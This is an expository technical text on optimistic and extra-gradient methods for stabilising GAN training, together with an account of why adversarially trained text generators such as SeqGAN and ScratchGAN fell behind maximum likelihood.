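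With $\eta = 0.1$ these are 0.9949 and 0.1005. The part of the motion that belongs to the smaller one disappears within a few steps, after which the distance to the origin shrinks by about 0.5 percent per step. With plain steps, the distance grows by a factor of 1.0050 per step. Under optimistic updates the players still circle the origin, going around about seven times in the roughly 454 steps it takes the distance to fall tenfold. Larger steps converge much faster, up to the best step size of ½, where the factor is 0.71. Above $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58, the method no longer converges from every starting point.

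### The extra-gradient step

The extra-gradient method, which goes back to Korpelevich in 1976, computes the opponent's next move instead of extrapolating it. Both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, return to where they started and then move along the new gradients. In the game $xy$,

$$\hat x = x_t - \eta y_t, \quad \hat y = y_t + \eta x_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \hat y, \quad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta \hat x$$

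From $(1,1)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, the trial point is $(0.9, 1.1)$ and the new position is $(0.89, 1.09)$, so the squared distance falls from 2 to 1.980. Every step multiplies the squared distance by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. The distance therefore again shrinks by about 0.5 percent per step, this time from the first step.

The return to the starting point is essential. If the players continued from the trial point, they would just be taking two plain steps.

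An extra-gradient step requires two gradient computations, and an optimistic step requires one. If the players save a computation by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point to make the next trial step, the successive trial points follow the optimistic update exactly. The names in the literature reflect this overlap. *Optimistic Mirror Descent in Saddle-Point Problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) uses "optimistic" for a method with a trial step and a return. Mirror descent is a generalisation of gradient descent that allows other measures of distance.

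### What the theorems guarantee

A bilinear game has the form $x^\top A y$, where the matrix $A$ couples two lists of numbers, $x$ and $y$. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that, in every such game, optimistic steps bring the last iterate close to an equilibrium, given a suitable starting point and a small enough step size. Earlier guarantees had concerned only averages over the run. The new bound doesn't go to zero for a fixed step size $\eta$. The remaining distance can be proportional to $\sqrt\eta$, so a more accurate answer requires smaller steps. Liang and Stokes showed that getting within a distance $\epsilon$ this way takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}\log(1/\epsilon)$ steps, so ten times the accuracy takes more than ten thousand times as many steps.

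They then proved a much better bound for square, invertible matrices. With a fixed step size, the distance falls exponentially, and the number of steps needed is

$$T = 16\,\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\mu_{\min}}\,\log\frac{4\sqrt2\,r}{\epsilon}$$

where $r$ bounds the distance at the start and $\mu_{\max}$ and $\mu_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $AA^\top$. In $xy$ both eigenvalues are 1, and each further tenfold cut takes at most 37 steps. The exact rate at their step size gives 29. De Montbrun and Renault later extended exponential convergence to every matrix and every starting point, with the exact rate. They also found the limit, which is the equilibrium closest to the starting point.

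The ratio of the eigenvalues strongly affects convergence speed in practice. Suppose one pair of parameters is coupled with strength 1 and another with strength 0.1. The strong pair limits the step size to about 0.5, and at that step size the weak pair needs about 1,800 steps to get ten times closer to the equilibrium. The pull toward the equilibrium comes entirely from the coupling, so weak coupling gives a weak pull. Liang and Stokes describe the coupling as both a curse and a blessing, because it slows plain steps near a stable equilibrium but is the only thing that lets the modified steps converge in a bilinear game.

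Real GANs are not bilinear. Mertikopoulos and colleagues went further with a condition that they call coherence. Write $z$ for the positions of both players and $v(z)$ for the gradient vector field. A problem is coherent if its Nash equilibria are exactly the points $z^*$ for which

$$v(z) \cdot (z^* - z) \geq 0 \quad \text{for all } z$$

so the field never points away from a solution. Every convex-concave game meets this condition. (In a convex-concave game, the value is bowl-shaped in the parameters of the player who lowers it and dome-shaped in those of the player who raises it.) Some other games meet it as well, such as

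$$f(x,y) = (x^4y^2 + x^2 + 1)(x^2y^4 - y^2 + 1)$$

with both players restricted to numbers between −1 and 1. For some values of $x$, this function has several peaks in $y$, but the origin is its only equilibrium and the field never points away from it.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues distinguish two extremes. A problem is strictly coherent if the field always points partly toward the solution, except at a solution. It is null-coherent if the field is always at right angles to that direction, as in $xy$. They proved that plain steps with suitably shrinking step sizes converge in strictly coherent problems. In null-coherent problems, the expected distance from a solution never decreases under plain steps. With extra-gradient steps, the last iterate converges in every coherent problem, getting closer to a solution at every step, if the gradients are exact and the step size is below a limit set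 by how quickly the field changes. For $xy$ the limit is 1, which agrees with the factor $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$.

Coherence is still a strong assumption for a GAN. It requires a Nash equilibrium that attracts the players, or at least doesn't repel them, from every point in the space. Berard and colleagues found trained generators at points that were not even local Nash equilibria, and Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that some GANs have no Nash equilibrium at all. The theorem explains why the extra step removes pure rotation, but it gives no guarantee for an image GAN.

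### Tests on GANs

Daskalakis and colleagues began with a Wasserstein GAN small enough to analyse. The data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on $v = (3,4)$. The generator shifts random noise by $\theta$, and the discriminator is a linear function with slope $w$. The value of the game is $w \cdot (v - \theta)$, which is $xy$ with the solution moved to $\theta = v$. Plain gradient steps cycled around $v$, while optimistic steps converged to it. Optimistic steps also worked with gradients estimated from samples, provided the batches were not too small.

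Daskalakis and colleagues tried the usual modifications, including a one-centred gradient penalty, momentum, and several discriminator steps per generator step. Each narrowed the cycle but did not remove it, and extra discriminator steps narrowed it the most. Training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would leave the generator with an ordinary minimisation problem, but a few extra steps only partly achieve this.

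They then trained GANs on artificial DNA sequences, whose true distribution was known. They drew 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides from a table giving the probability of each nucleotide at each position. For each optimiser and learning rate, they trained 50 models and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true distributions. When they picked each model by its discriminator loss on held-out data, optimistic steps gave lower divergences than plain gradient steps with or without momentum. When they used the model from the end of training instead, an optimistic version of Adam gave the lowest divergence.

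Adam divides a running average of the gradients by an estimate of their typical size. Optimistic Adam combines this with the optimistic update by taking twice the current result minus the previous one. Daskalakis and colleagues tested both optimisers on CIFAR-10 photographs with the published WGAN-GP settings and compared Inception scores. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step per generator step did best. Ordinary Adam did poorly with one discriminator step and still scored lower with the usual five. They then compared the two best set-ups using 35 runs each.

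The result with one discriminator step fits the theory, because optimistic updates rely on the opponent's next move being predictable from its last one. If the discriminator takes five steps between the generator's updates, the generator's previous gradient predicts its next one less well. On the DNA data, too, optimistic updates did better with one discriminator step than with five.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues added extra-gradient steps to Adam and to RMSprop, another optimiser with adaptive step sizes, and tested them on data from 16 two-dimensional bell curves in a 4 × 4 grid. Without the extra step, the generators collapsed onto some of the curves or moved back and forth between them, and with it they learned the grid much more reliably. The comparison used equal numbers of iterations, which favours the extra-gradient method because it computes two gradients per iteration. They also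 trained Wasserstein GANs on CelebA and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, averaged over eight runs, the extra-gradient version had better Inception scores and Fréchet distances after an initial warm-up.

Liang and Stokes found less favourable results when they compared several of these methods under identical conditions, with 16 random starts each. In one task the generator had to learn the spread and orientation of a bell-shaped cloud of points, and in the other it had to learn eight bell curves arranged around a circle. Consensus optimisation was clearly ahead on the first task but lost its advantage on the second, even though Liang and Stokes prove that it is the same algorithm as a version of the extra-gradient step in a bilinear game. They cite a large 2017 comparison by Lucic and colleagues in which most improvements from new GAN algorithms vanished after careful tuning and repeated runs. The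 gains on CIFAR-10 are still encouraging, but they come from small networks and from the teams that proposed the methods.

### Averaging the weights

Players who circle a solution surround it, so the average of their positions may be close to it even if no single position is. In the game $xy$ with alternating steps, adding up all of the first player's updates gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} y_t = \frac{x_0 - x_T}{\eta T}$$

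Because $x_T$ stays on an ellipse, the right-hand side shrinks as the run gets longer, and so does the average of $x$. From $(1,1)$ with $\eta = 0.1$, both averages are within 0.024 of zero after 1,000 steps, but the last iterate is still at least 1.35 from the origin.

Simultaneous steps need more care because the players spiral outward and $x_T$ grows. With a step size of $1/\sqrt T$, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of only about 1.65 over $T$ steps, and the error of the average falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. The same rate is the standard guarantee for convex-concave games in which the players stay within a bounded region. Optimistic steps improve the rate to $1/T$.

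The proof rests on regret, the average amount by which the best single choice in hindsight would have beaten a player's actual moves. Gradient steps with a suitable step size make both players' regrets shrink toward zero. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the averages. In a convex-concave game,

$$f(\bar x, y) \leq \frac1T\sum_t f(x_t, y), \qquad f(x, \bar y) \geq \frac1T\sum_t f(x, y_t)$$

for every $x$ and $y$. Together with the definition of regret, these inequalities imply that neither player can gain more than the sum of the two regrets by leaving $(\bar x, \bar y)$ alone. The average pair is therefore close to an equilibrium, even if the players themselves never settle.

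Both inequalities depend on the value function having a shape that it doesn't have when the players are neural networks. A second example in Daskalakis and colleagues' paper shows the problem. The generator multiplies random noise $z$ by a weight $V$, and the data have standard deviation $\sigma$. Because the noise is symmetric, $V = \sigma$ and $V = -\sigma$ are both perfect, but their average, $V = 0$, gives a generator that always produces the same output.

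Mertikopoulos and colleagues accordingly wrote that averaging "offers no tangible benefits" beyond the convex-concave case. In experiments, it did. Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018), in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, kept averages of the generator's weights outside the training loop, so that the averages had no effect on the game. The averaged generators scored better than the current ones on several image datasets, with different networks and GAN losses. One of their averages gives recent weights more influence:

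$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\theta_t$$

Averaging helps if the window is long compared with the period of the oscillation. Suppose the weights go around a circle with a step size of 0.1, which takes about 63 steps per turn. With $\beta = 0.9$, the average covers roughly the last ten steps and moves on a circle 0.73 times the size of the original. With $\beta = 0.999$, it covers about a thousand steps, or 16 turns, and its circle is 100 times smaller than the original. If the step size is 0.001, one turn takes about 6,300 steps, and $\beta = 0.999$ shrinks the circle only to 0.71 times its size.

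The example with $V = \sigma$ and $V = -\sigma$ suggests why a moving average can work even where the general proof fails. Weights from a short stretch of training are usually close together, and a network behaves almost linearly over a small enough region. Two distant solutions with the same output are unlikely to fall within one averaging window. Averaging does not affect training, so it does not stop the discriminator from forgetting or the generator from moving between modes.

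### Two learning rates

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium* proves that this method converges under certain assumptions, using a theory of processes that run at different speeds. If the discriminator learns fast enough relative to the generator, it stays near its best response, and the generator in effect trains against that response.

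The Dirac-GAN violates the assumptions. Let the generator's rate be $a$ and the discriminator's rate be $b$. With infinitely small steps,

$$\dot\theta = -a\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \dot\psi = b\theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

The quantity $\theta^2/a + \psi^2/b$ never changes, so the circle becomes an ellipse and the players still go around it forever. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are $\pm i f'(0)\sqrt{ab}$, which are purely imaginary for any choice of rates. The discriminator also has no best response to stay near, because a steeper slope is always better while the generator is off the data.

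Separate learning rates for the two players are more useful once something else damps the dynamics. With an R1 penalty of strength $\gamma = 0.2$ and equal learning rates of 1, the Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues are $-0.1 \pm 0.49i$. Lowering the generator's rate to 0.04 makes both eigenvalues exactly $-0.1$. The players then approach the equilibrium as fast as before but without circling it, so training can safely use larger steps.

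### Noise, curvature and cost

GAN training estimates its gradients from batches of samples, and the resulting noise weakens the case for optimistic and extra-gradient steps. In the game $xy$, suppose every gradient that an extra-gradient step uses has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The players then settle at a typical distance of about $1.4\sigma$ from the solution, and a smaller step size doesn't bring them closer. In ordinary training, smaller steps help because the pull toward the solution is proportional to $\eta$ and the squared effect of the noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. With extra-gradient steps in this game, the pull is also proportional to $\eta^2$, so smaller steps weaken it as much as they reduce the squared effect of the noise.

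Gradually shrinking the step size, the usual remedy for noise, doesn't help either. With a step size of $0.1/n$ at step $n$, even an infinitely long run with exact gradients reduces the distance to the equilibrium by less than 1 percent. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove convergence with noisy gradients only for strictly coherent problems, where plain steps also converge under the same conditions. Their theorems therefore show no advantage for the extra step with noisy gradients.

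A longer trial step is one way to fix this. Liang and Stokes analysed a version of the method, without noise, that uses a trial step of size $\gamma$ and a separate step size $\eta$ for the move itself. In $xy$ the pull towards the equilibrium is then proportional to $\gamma\eta$. If $\gamma = 1$ and the gradients are noisy, the typical distance from the equilibrium is about $0.47\sigma$ at $\eta = 0.1$ and $0.14\sigma$ at $\eta = 0.01$, so reducing $\eta$ helps again.

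But a long trial step can be harmful where the value function is curved. Li and colleagues tested several methods on the game

$$3\theta^2 + \phi^2 + 4\theta\phi$$

in which one player chooses $\theta$ to lower the value and the other chooses $\phi$ to raise it. Plain steps of size 0.1 converged to the origin, while the method with a trial step of 1 and an actual step of 0.3 diverged. Both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −2, so a trial step of 1 jumps past the origin to the other side. The gradients there point back the way the players came, and the actual step moves them farther out. With a trial step of 0.1 the same method converges. The game also illustrates another limitation, because the origin isn't a Nash equilibrium. The second player could gain by moving $\phi$ in either direction, so reaching the origin isn't a success in the game's own terms.

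The weak inward pull also explains why the extra-gradient method ended up on the loop in Hsieh and colleagues' first example. At each step, the small term they added to $xy$ pushes the players outward in proportion to $\varepsilon\eta$, while the extra-gradient step pulls them inward in proportion to $\eta^2$. Once the step size falls below $\varepsilon$, the push is stronger than the pull and the players drift out to the loop.

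No change to the step can be expected to solve every game. De Montbrun and Renault cite a proof that finding even an approximate local solution of a general min-max problem is PPAD-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for it is known. They also show that optimistic steps can fail in bilinear games that aren't zero-sum. For example, if both players want to raise $xy$, optimistic steps can send $x$ and $y$ to infinity, which benefits both players but isn't convergence. Optimistic steps do converge, with a small enough step size, if one player's payoff is a negative multiple of the other's, so a difference in scale alone between the two rewards doesn't prevent convergence.

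The extra-gradient method roughly doubles the computation per step, and the optimistic method needs memory for one more set of gradients. Neither requirement is prohibitive, but optimistic steps did not replace ordinary ones. De Montbrun and Renault wrote in 2022 that most GANs still used plain gradient descent and ascent. R3GAN and the later image GANs built on its loss relied mainly on other measures, such as gradient penalties, for stability.

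## Why adversarially trained text generators fell behind maximum likelihood

The fixes described so far come from GANs that make images or points in space. Between 2016 and 2019 several teams trained GANs on text, and most of these did worse than maximum likelihood, the simpler method of training a model to predict the next word of real text. Text GANs are a closer precedent for attacker-defender training than image GANs because an attacker, like a text GAN's generator, learns from scores given to text it has sampled. The scores below come from models that are tiny by current standards, and the much larger language models that followed still begin training with maximum likelihood.

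### Exposure bias

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

averaged over real texts $w_1, \dots, w_T$. The model always predicts the next word of a real prefix, whatever it would have written itself, a practice known as teacher forcing. When the finished model writes, however, it has to continue its own words. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias. Their concern was that one odd word would put the model in a context unlike any in its training, where further mistakes become more likely. A model that goes wrong at one word in a hundred makes at least one mistake in 18 percent of 20-word sentences and in 63 percent of 100-word passages, even before any such snowballing.

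*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed an early remedy. For each word, the model randomly receives either the real previous word or its own prediction, and the share of real words falls during training. On image captioning, this raised BLEU-4 from 28.8 to 30.6, while a model given only its own predictions as input from the start scored 11.2. BLEU-4 measures overlap with reference captions in sequences of up to four words.

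Scheduled sampling still takes its target words from the reference text, and these may no longer fit what the model has written. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", so the method trains it to write "walk" again.

A GAN seemed to avoid both problems because its generator trains on its own samples and its discriminator scores a text without needing a correct word for each position. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) attributes exposure bias to how models are trained, not to their design, so a different training method could in principle remove it.

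### Why the gradient stops at a sampled word

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, then samples one word according to those probabilities. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 and picks the first word if $u$ is below 0.5, the second if $u$ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise. If $u = 0.4$, it picks the first word, and it would still do so if that word's probability rose to 0.51. The sample changes only if the probability drops to 0.4 or lower, and then it jumps to a different word. The derivative of the sampled word with respect to the model's weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the chain rule multiplies the discriminator's gradient by that zero.

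The discriminator's output has a gradient with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. But a slightly shifted embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes this obstacle and a second one, which is that the discriminator scores only finished texts, while the generator has to choose one word at a time.

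### SeqGAN, with the discriminator as the reward

SeqGAN gets around the first obstacle with the policy gradient that attackers and defenders now use. The generator samples a text, and the discriminator's probability that the text is real becomes its reward. For the second obstacle, SeqGAN uses rollouts. To value the word at position $t$, the generator completes the text $N$ times from that point, and the discriminator scores every completion:

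$$Q(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D(Y^n), \qquad t < T$$

$Y^n$ is the $n$-th completed text. If three completions score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, the word's value is their average, 0.4. The last word needs no rollouts because the text is already complete. The update then weights the gradient of each word's log-probability by that word's value. This takes a lot of computation. With $N = 10$ and texts of 20 words, the discriminator has to score 191 texts to train the generator on one.

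The full procedure has five steps.

1. Train the generator by maximum likelihood on real text.
2. Sample texts from it, and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Let the generator sample new texts, value each word by rollouts and take policy-gradient steps.
4. Retrain the discriminator on fresh samples and an equal number of real texts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until training converges.

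Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data, so that they knew the true distribution. A network with random weights, the oracle, produced 10,000 sequences of 20 symbols as training data. The test score was the average negative log-probability that the oracle gave to sequences generated by each trained model, so lower was better. Maximum likelihood scored 9.038, scheduled sampling 8.985 and SeqGAN 8.736. They also had 70 experts on Chinese poetry judge 20 real poems, 20 from SeqGAN and 20 from maximum likelihood. The experts judged 54 percent of SeqGAN's poems to be written by humans, compared with 42 percent for maximum likelihood and 60 percent for the real poems.

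Training was sensitive to the balance between the generator and the discriminator. If the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then gave it misleading rewards. Updating the discriminator frequently made training stable.

Pretraining mattered even more. When Yu and colleagues cut the maximum likelihood phase to 20 epochs, far short of convergence, adversarial training was slow and unstable. The discriminator recognised nearly every generated sequence, so nearly every word got the same low reward. Equal rewards carry no information. If every text $x$ gets the reward $c$, the average policy gradient is

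$$c \sum_x p_\theta(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = c\, \nabla_\theta \sum_x p_\theta(x) = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In an image GAN, even a firmly rejected image comes with a slope that gives a direction for improvement, and Goodfellow and colleagues' stronger generator loss magnifies that slope. A rejected sentence comes with a single number, which helps only if other sentences got different ones.

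An untrained generator has little chance of finding a sentence that scores better. Ranzato and colleagues estimated a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, which gives between $10^{40}$ and $10^{120}$ possible sentences. Their reinforcement learning method, which used BLEU and a similar overlap score as the reward, therefore started from a model already trained with maximum likelihood and gradually moved away from it.

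### Blending words instead of choosing one

The other workaround replaces the sampled word with a weighted blend of words, which can change by small amounts. The best-known version is the Gumbel-softmax, from 2016. It draws a random number $g_i$ for each word $i$ from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and computes the weights

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

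The word with the largest $\log p_i + g_i$ is an exact sample, because word $i$ has the largest value with probability $p_i$. The randomness is in the numbers $g_i$, which don't depend on the model, so the weights $y_i$ have a derivative with respect to the model's probabilities.

The parameter $\tau$ sets how much the words blend. With the same probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and random numbers of 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the weights at $\tau = 1$ are about 0.37, 0.54 and 0.09, a mixture that no real text contains. At $\tau = 0.1$ the second word has 98 percent of the weight, which is close to choosing a single word. But the derivative of a weight with respect to its own word's log-probability is $y_i(1-y_i)/\tau$. When $\tau$ is small, this derivative is close to zero for most draws and very large, up to $1/(4\tau)$, for the few in which two words nearly tie.

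*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between two kinds of error. Policy gradients are correct on average but noisy, while relaxations such as the Gumbel-softmax are less noisy but systematically wrong, because they train the generator on blends of words that it will never output. The paper cites an earlier comparison by Semeniuta and colleagues in which methods that kept real words did better than relaxations.

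Blending is also possible without a discriminator. Ranzato and colleagues tried feeding a model the few most likely words from the previous step, weighted by their probabilities. In *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2021) used a group of similar words in the same way and reported better scores on several text generation tasks.

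### Scores that reward repetition

SeqGAN's successors changed how the discriminator's signal reached the generator. RankGAN rewarded texts for how they ranked against others, and LeakGAN passed features from inside the discriminator to the generator. Both reported better scores than SeqGAN on the artificial task. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) argued that such scores did not show that GANs wrote better text, because they measured quality but not variety. A generator that repeats the one sequence the oracle finds most likely gets an excellent score. Similarly, a generator that repeats one good sentence gets a perfect BLEU score when its output is compared with a whole collection of real sentences.

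They demonstrated this with the sampling temperature $\alpha$, a setting that any language model has. It raises each word's probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Lower temperatures favour likely words, so the text becomes safer and less varied. At $\alpha = 0$ the model always writes the same text.

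| Method | Score on the artificial task (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 9.40 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 5.50 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.001$ | 4.58 |

The GAN scores come from the papers that introduced each GAN. Caccia and colleagues beat all of them with an ordinary language model by lowering its temperature, without further training. The best score in the table comes from a model that repeats a single sequence. A GAN could therefore have scored better than maximum likelihood just by producing less varied text.

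### The temperature sweep

Measuring both quality and variety does not show which of two models is better if one scores higher on quality and the other on variety. Caccia and colleagues therefore generated text from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against variety, which gives each model a curve instead of a point. One model is better throughout if its quality is higher than the other's at every level of variety.

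The comparison of adversarial and maximum likelihood generators used three pairs of measures. On the artificial task, the oracle's score measured quality, and the probability the generator gave to held-out sequences measured variety. On EMNLP 2017 News, a collection of news sentences, BLEU measured quality and Self-BLEU measured variety. Self-BLEU compares generated sentences with each other, so a lower value means more variety. For the third pair, one language model trained on real text and scored the generated text, and another trained on the generated text and scored real text. The second model does badly if the generated text lacks things that real text contains.

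The BLEU results on news show why a single temperature is not enough. Each value below measures overlap in sequences of up to five words.

| Text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training data | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Maximum likelihood, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 0.32 | 0.41 |

At this temperature, maximum likelihood beat LeakGAN on both measures. It beat SeqGAN on quality but was less varied. Across the whole curve, maximum likelihood had a better trade-off between quality and variety than every GAN trained with policy gradients, including SeqGAN. It also beat the feature mover GAN, the leading text GAN without policy gradients. The results were the same on the language-model measures and the artificial task, except that Cooperative Training, another method without policy gradients, equalled maximum likelihood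 on the artificial task but did worse on real text.

The comparison was fairly generous to the GANs. The BLEU scores for SeqGAN and LeakGAN came from *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey by the creators of both systems. Caccia and colleagues also built their own GAN, which combined SeqGAN with later improvements, and ran 300 trials to find good settings for it, six times as many as for maximum likelihood. The best versions of this GAN had the smallest learning rates and a lot of pretraining, so they were the ones that changed the maximum likelihood model least.

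Lowering the temperature at each word trades variety for quality, but it reduces randomness too much at the start of a sentence, compared with lowering the temperature of the distribution over whole sentences. Caccia and colleagues therefore also tried beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step, and rejecting texts to which the generator assigned low probability. Maximum likelihood still beat their GAN.

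Raising the temperature during training reduced variety across 30 GANs, although the LeakGAN paper had recommended it to increase variety. A generator can cancel a training temperature of 2 by doubling its raw scores, which makes its choices narrower once the temperature goes back to 1.

BLEU is a weak measure of quality. When Caccia and colleagues chose the temperature at which their language model matched the BLEU score of real news, its sentences often made little sense. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues found that a simple model that looks at only the previous four words had a BLEU score of 20.67, compared with 20.73 for real news, although its samples were very poor. Language-model scores are therefore stronger evidence against text GANs than BLEU is, but they may favour maximum likelihood because the scoring models were trained that way.

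### Training a text GAN from scratch

Pretraining may keep text GANs close to the maximum likelihood solution and so prevent them from finding a better one. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained ScratchGAN without pretraining, using policy gradients and relying mainly on three changes.

Its discriminator read each text word by word and gave a reward after every word, so the generator got some signal even if the whole sentence was obviously fake. The reward for word $t$ and the total that the generator tried to increase were

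$$r_t = 2D(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) - 1, \qquad R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,s-t}\, r_s$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. These rewards lie between −1 and 1 and replace SeqGAN's costly rollouts. The best value of $\gamma$ on the news data was 0.23, so a reward three words ahead counted for only about 1 percent. On WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text, the best value was 0.79, which gives the same reward a weight of 49 percent.

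Large batches of 512 or 768 texts reduced the noise in the policy gradient. Sampling extra texts takes little computation, and the larger batches helped most when the team added its changes one at a time. Finally, the team regularised the discriminator with dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation. This kept it from memorising the training data, which would have made its rewards less useful on new text.

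ScratchGAN trained stably, with no divergence or collapse in 50 runs from different random starts. Its quality was measured by Fréchet embedding distance, a text version of the score used for images, where lower is better. ScratchGAN reached 0.015 on the news data, while a similar earlier design without pretraining reached 0.084.

ScratchGAN's results against maximum likelihood were mixed. Its Fréchet distance was slightly better on both datasets, which suggests that its sentences captured overall meaning somewhat better. But it made more local mistakes, and its text was less varied according to the language-model measures. On held-out news, its perplexity was 154, compared with 42 for maximum likelihood. A perplexity of 42 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. At these perplexities, a real 20-word sentence is about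 200 billion times less probable under ScratchGAN than under maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood minimises perplexity, so the measure favours it, but a gap this large still means that ScratchGAN gave very little probability to much real text.

Several remedies from image GANs did not help. Training against past versions of the generator and discriminator, which is similar to the replay method, did no better than training a single pair. Taking five discriminator steps per generator step failed, as did combining a Wasserstein loss with an approximate gradient through the sampled word. A generator that produced word embeddings directly, without choosing words, also failed.

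### How serious exposure bias was

Exposure bias, the problem that motivated text GANs, turned out to be small, at least in the models of the time. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested for it by having a transformer trained on Wikipedia text continue both real prefixes and prefixes it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have continued real prefixes much better than its own, and the gap should have grown with longer prefixes.

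Automatic scores for quality and variety differed by about 1 percent or less. Human raters scored the continuations of real prefixes about 1 percent higher for quality and 3 percent higher for how well they fitted the context. Neither difference clearly grew as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words. The model also recovered from much worse prefixes. When the words of a real prefix were shuffled, the next words the model wrote were worse, but the effect faded as it kept writing.

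He and colleagues also question the idea that teacher forcing optimises the wrong objective. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real text distribution to the distribution of the model's own samples. A model that reached zero divergence would generate text with exactly the real distribution when continuing its own prefixes, even though it had seen only real prefixes in training.

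Their test did detect the benefit that text GANs were supposed to have. ScratchGAN mostly predicted the next word better after its own prefixes than after real ones, as expected of a model that trains on its own samples. RankGAN, which starts from maximum likelihood, still did slightly better after real prefixes. ScratchGAN avoided exposure bias but didn't generate better text overall, which is further evidence that exposure bias was not the main limit on quality.

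He et al. note that nobody has defined exposure bias precisely, so their ratios are only a proxy for it, and a model that ignored context entirely would pass their test. *Rethinking Exposure Bias In Language Modeling* (2019), which gave SeqGAN denser rewards to stabilise it, had measured exposure bias by comparing how well a model completes familiar and unfamiliar prefixes. He et al. object that this comparison measures how well a model handles new text in general.

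### Which causes come from text and which from the game

The noise in the rewards comes from discreteness, which leaves the generator with only the scores of a few samples to learn from. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues point to a result that shows what this costs. If the reward for a text $x$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p_\theta(x)$, the average policy gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\right]$$

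which is exactly the maximum likelihood gradient. A perfect discriminator supplies this reward, because at its best response $D/(1-D)$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_\theta$. With that reward, adversarial training would estimate from its own samples what maximum likelihood reads straight off the data. The difference is large where the generator is weak. If the generator writes a particular real sentence once in a million tries, a batch of 512 samples has about a 0.05 percent chance of including it. Maximum likelihood gets the sentence from the dataset.

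A GAN's reward might in principle favor fluent text over complete coverage, which was a legitimate reason to try adversarial training. But changing the reward does not remove the noise in training.

A discriminator can win too early in any adversarial training, including that of image GANs. Discrete text makes this problem worse, because the generator gets no direction for improvement when all its samples receive the same reward. Pretraining and per-word rewards both reduce the problem, and a generator that already writes well is much more likely to get useful scores. Since 2025, discriminators have returned in the training of large language models, which already write well when adversarial training begins.

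The loss of variety also comes mainly from adversarial training, for the same reason as in image GANs. As soon as Caccia and colleagues switched their GAN from maximum likelihood to adversarial training, the randomness of its output fell sharply and the probability it gave to held-out text dropped. Maximum likelihood penalises lost variety directly, without relying on a discriminator to detect it. If a kind of sentence makes up 10 percent of the data and the model halves its probability, the average loss goes up by $0.1 \times \log 2$, about 0.07.

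The strength of maximum likelihood is a third, largely separate cause. A model that writes one word at a time can compute the exact probability of any text, so it can be trained on that probability without an opponent or sampling. Image GANs competed with older methods that produced blurry pictures, whereas text GANs competed with a method that already worked well and was easier to train.

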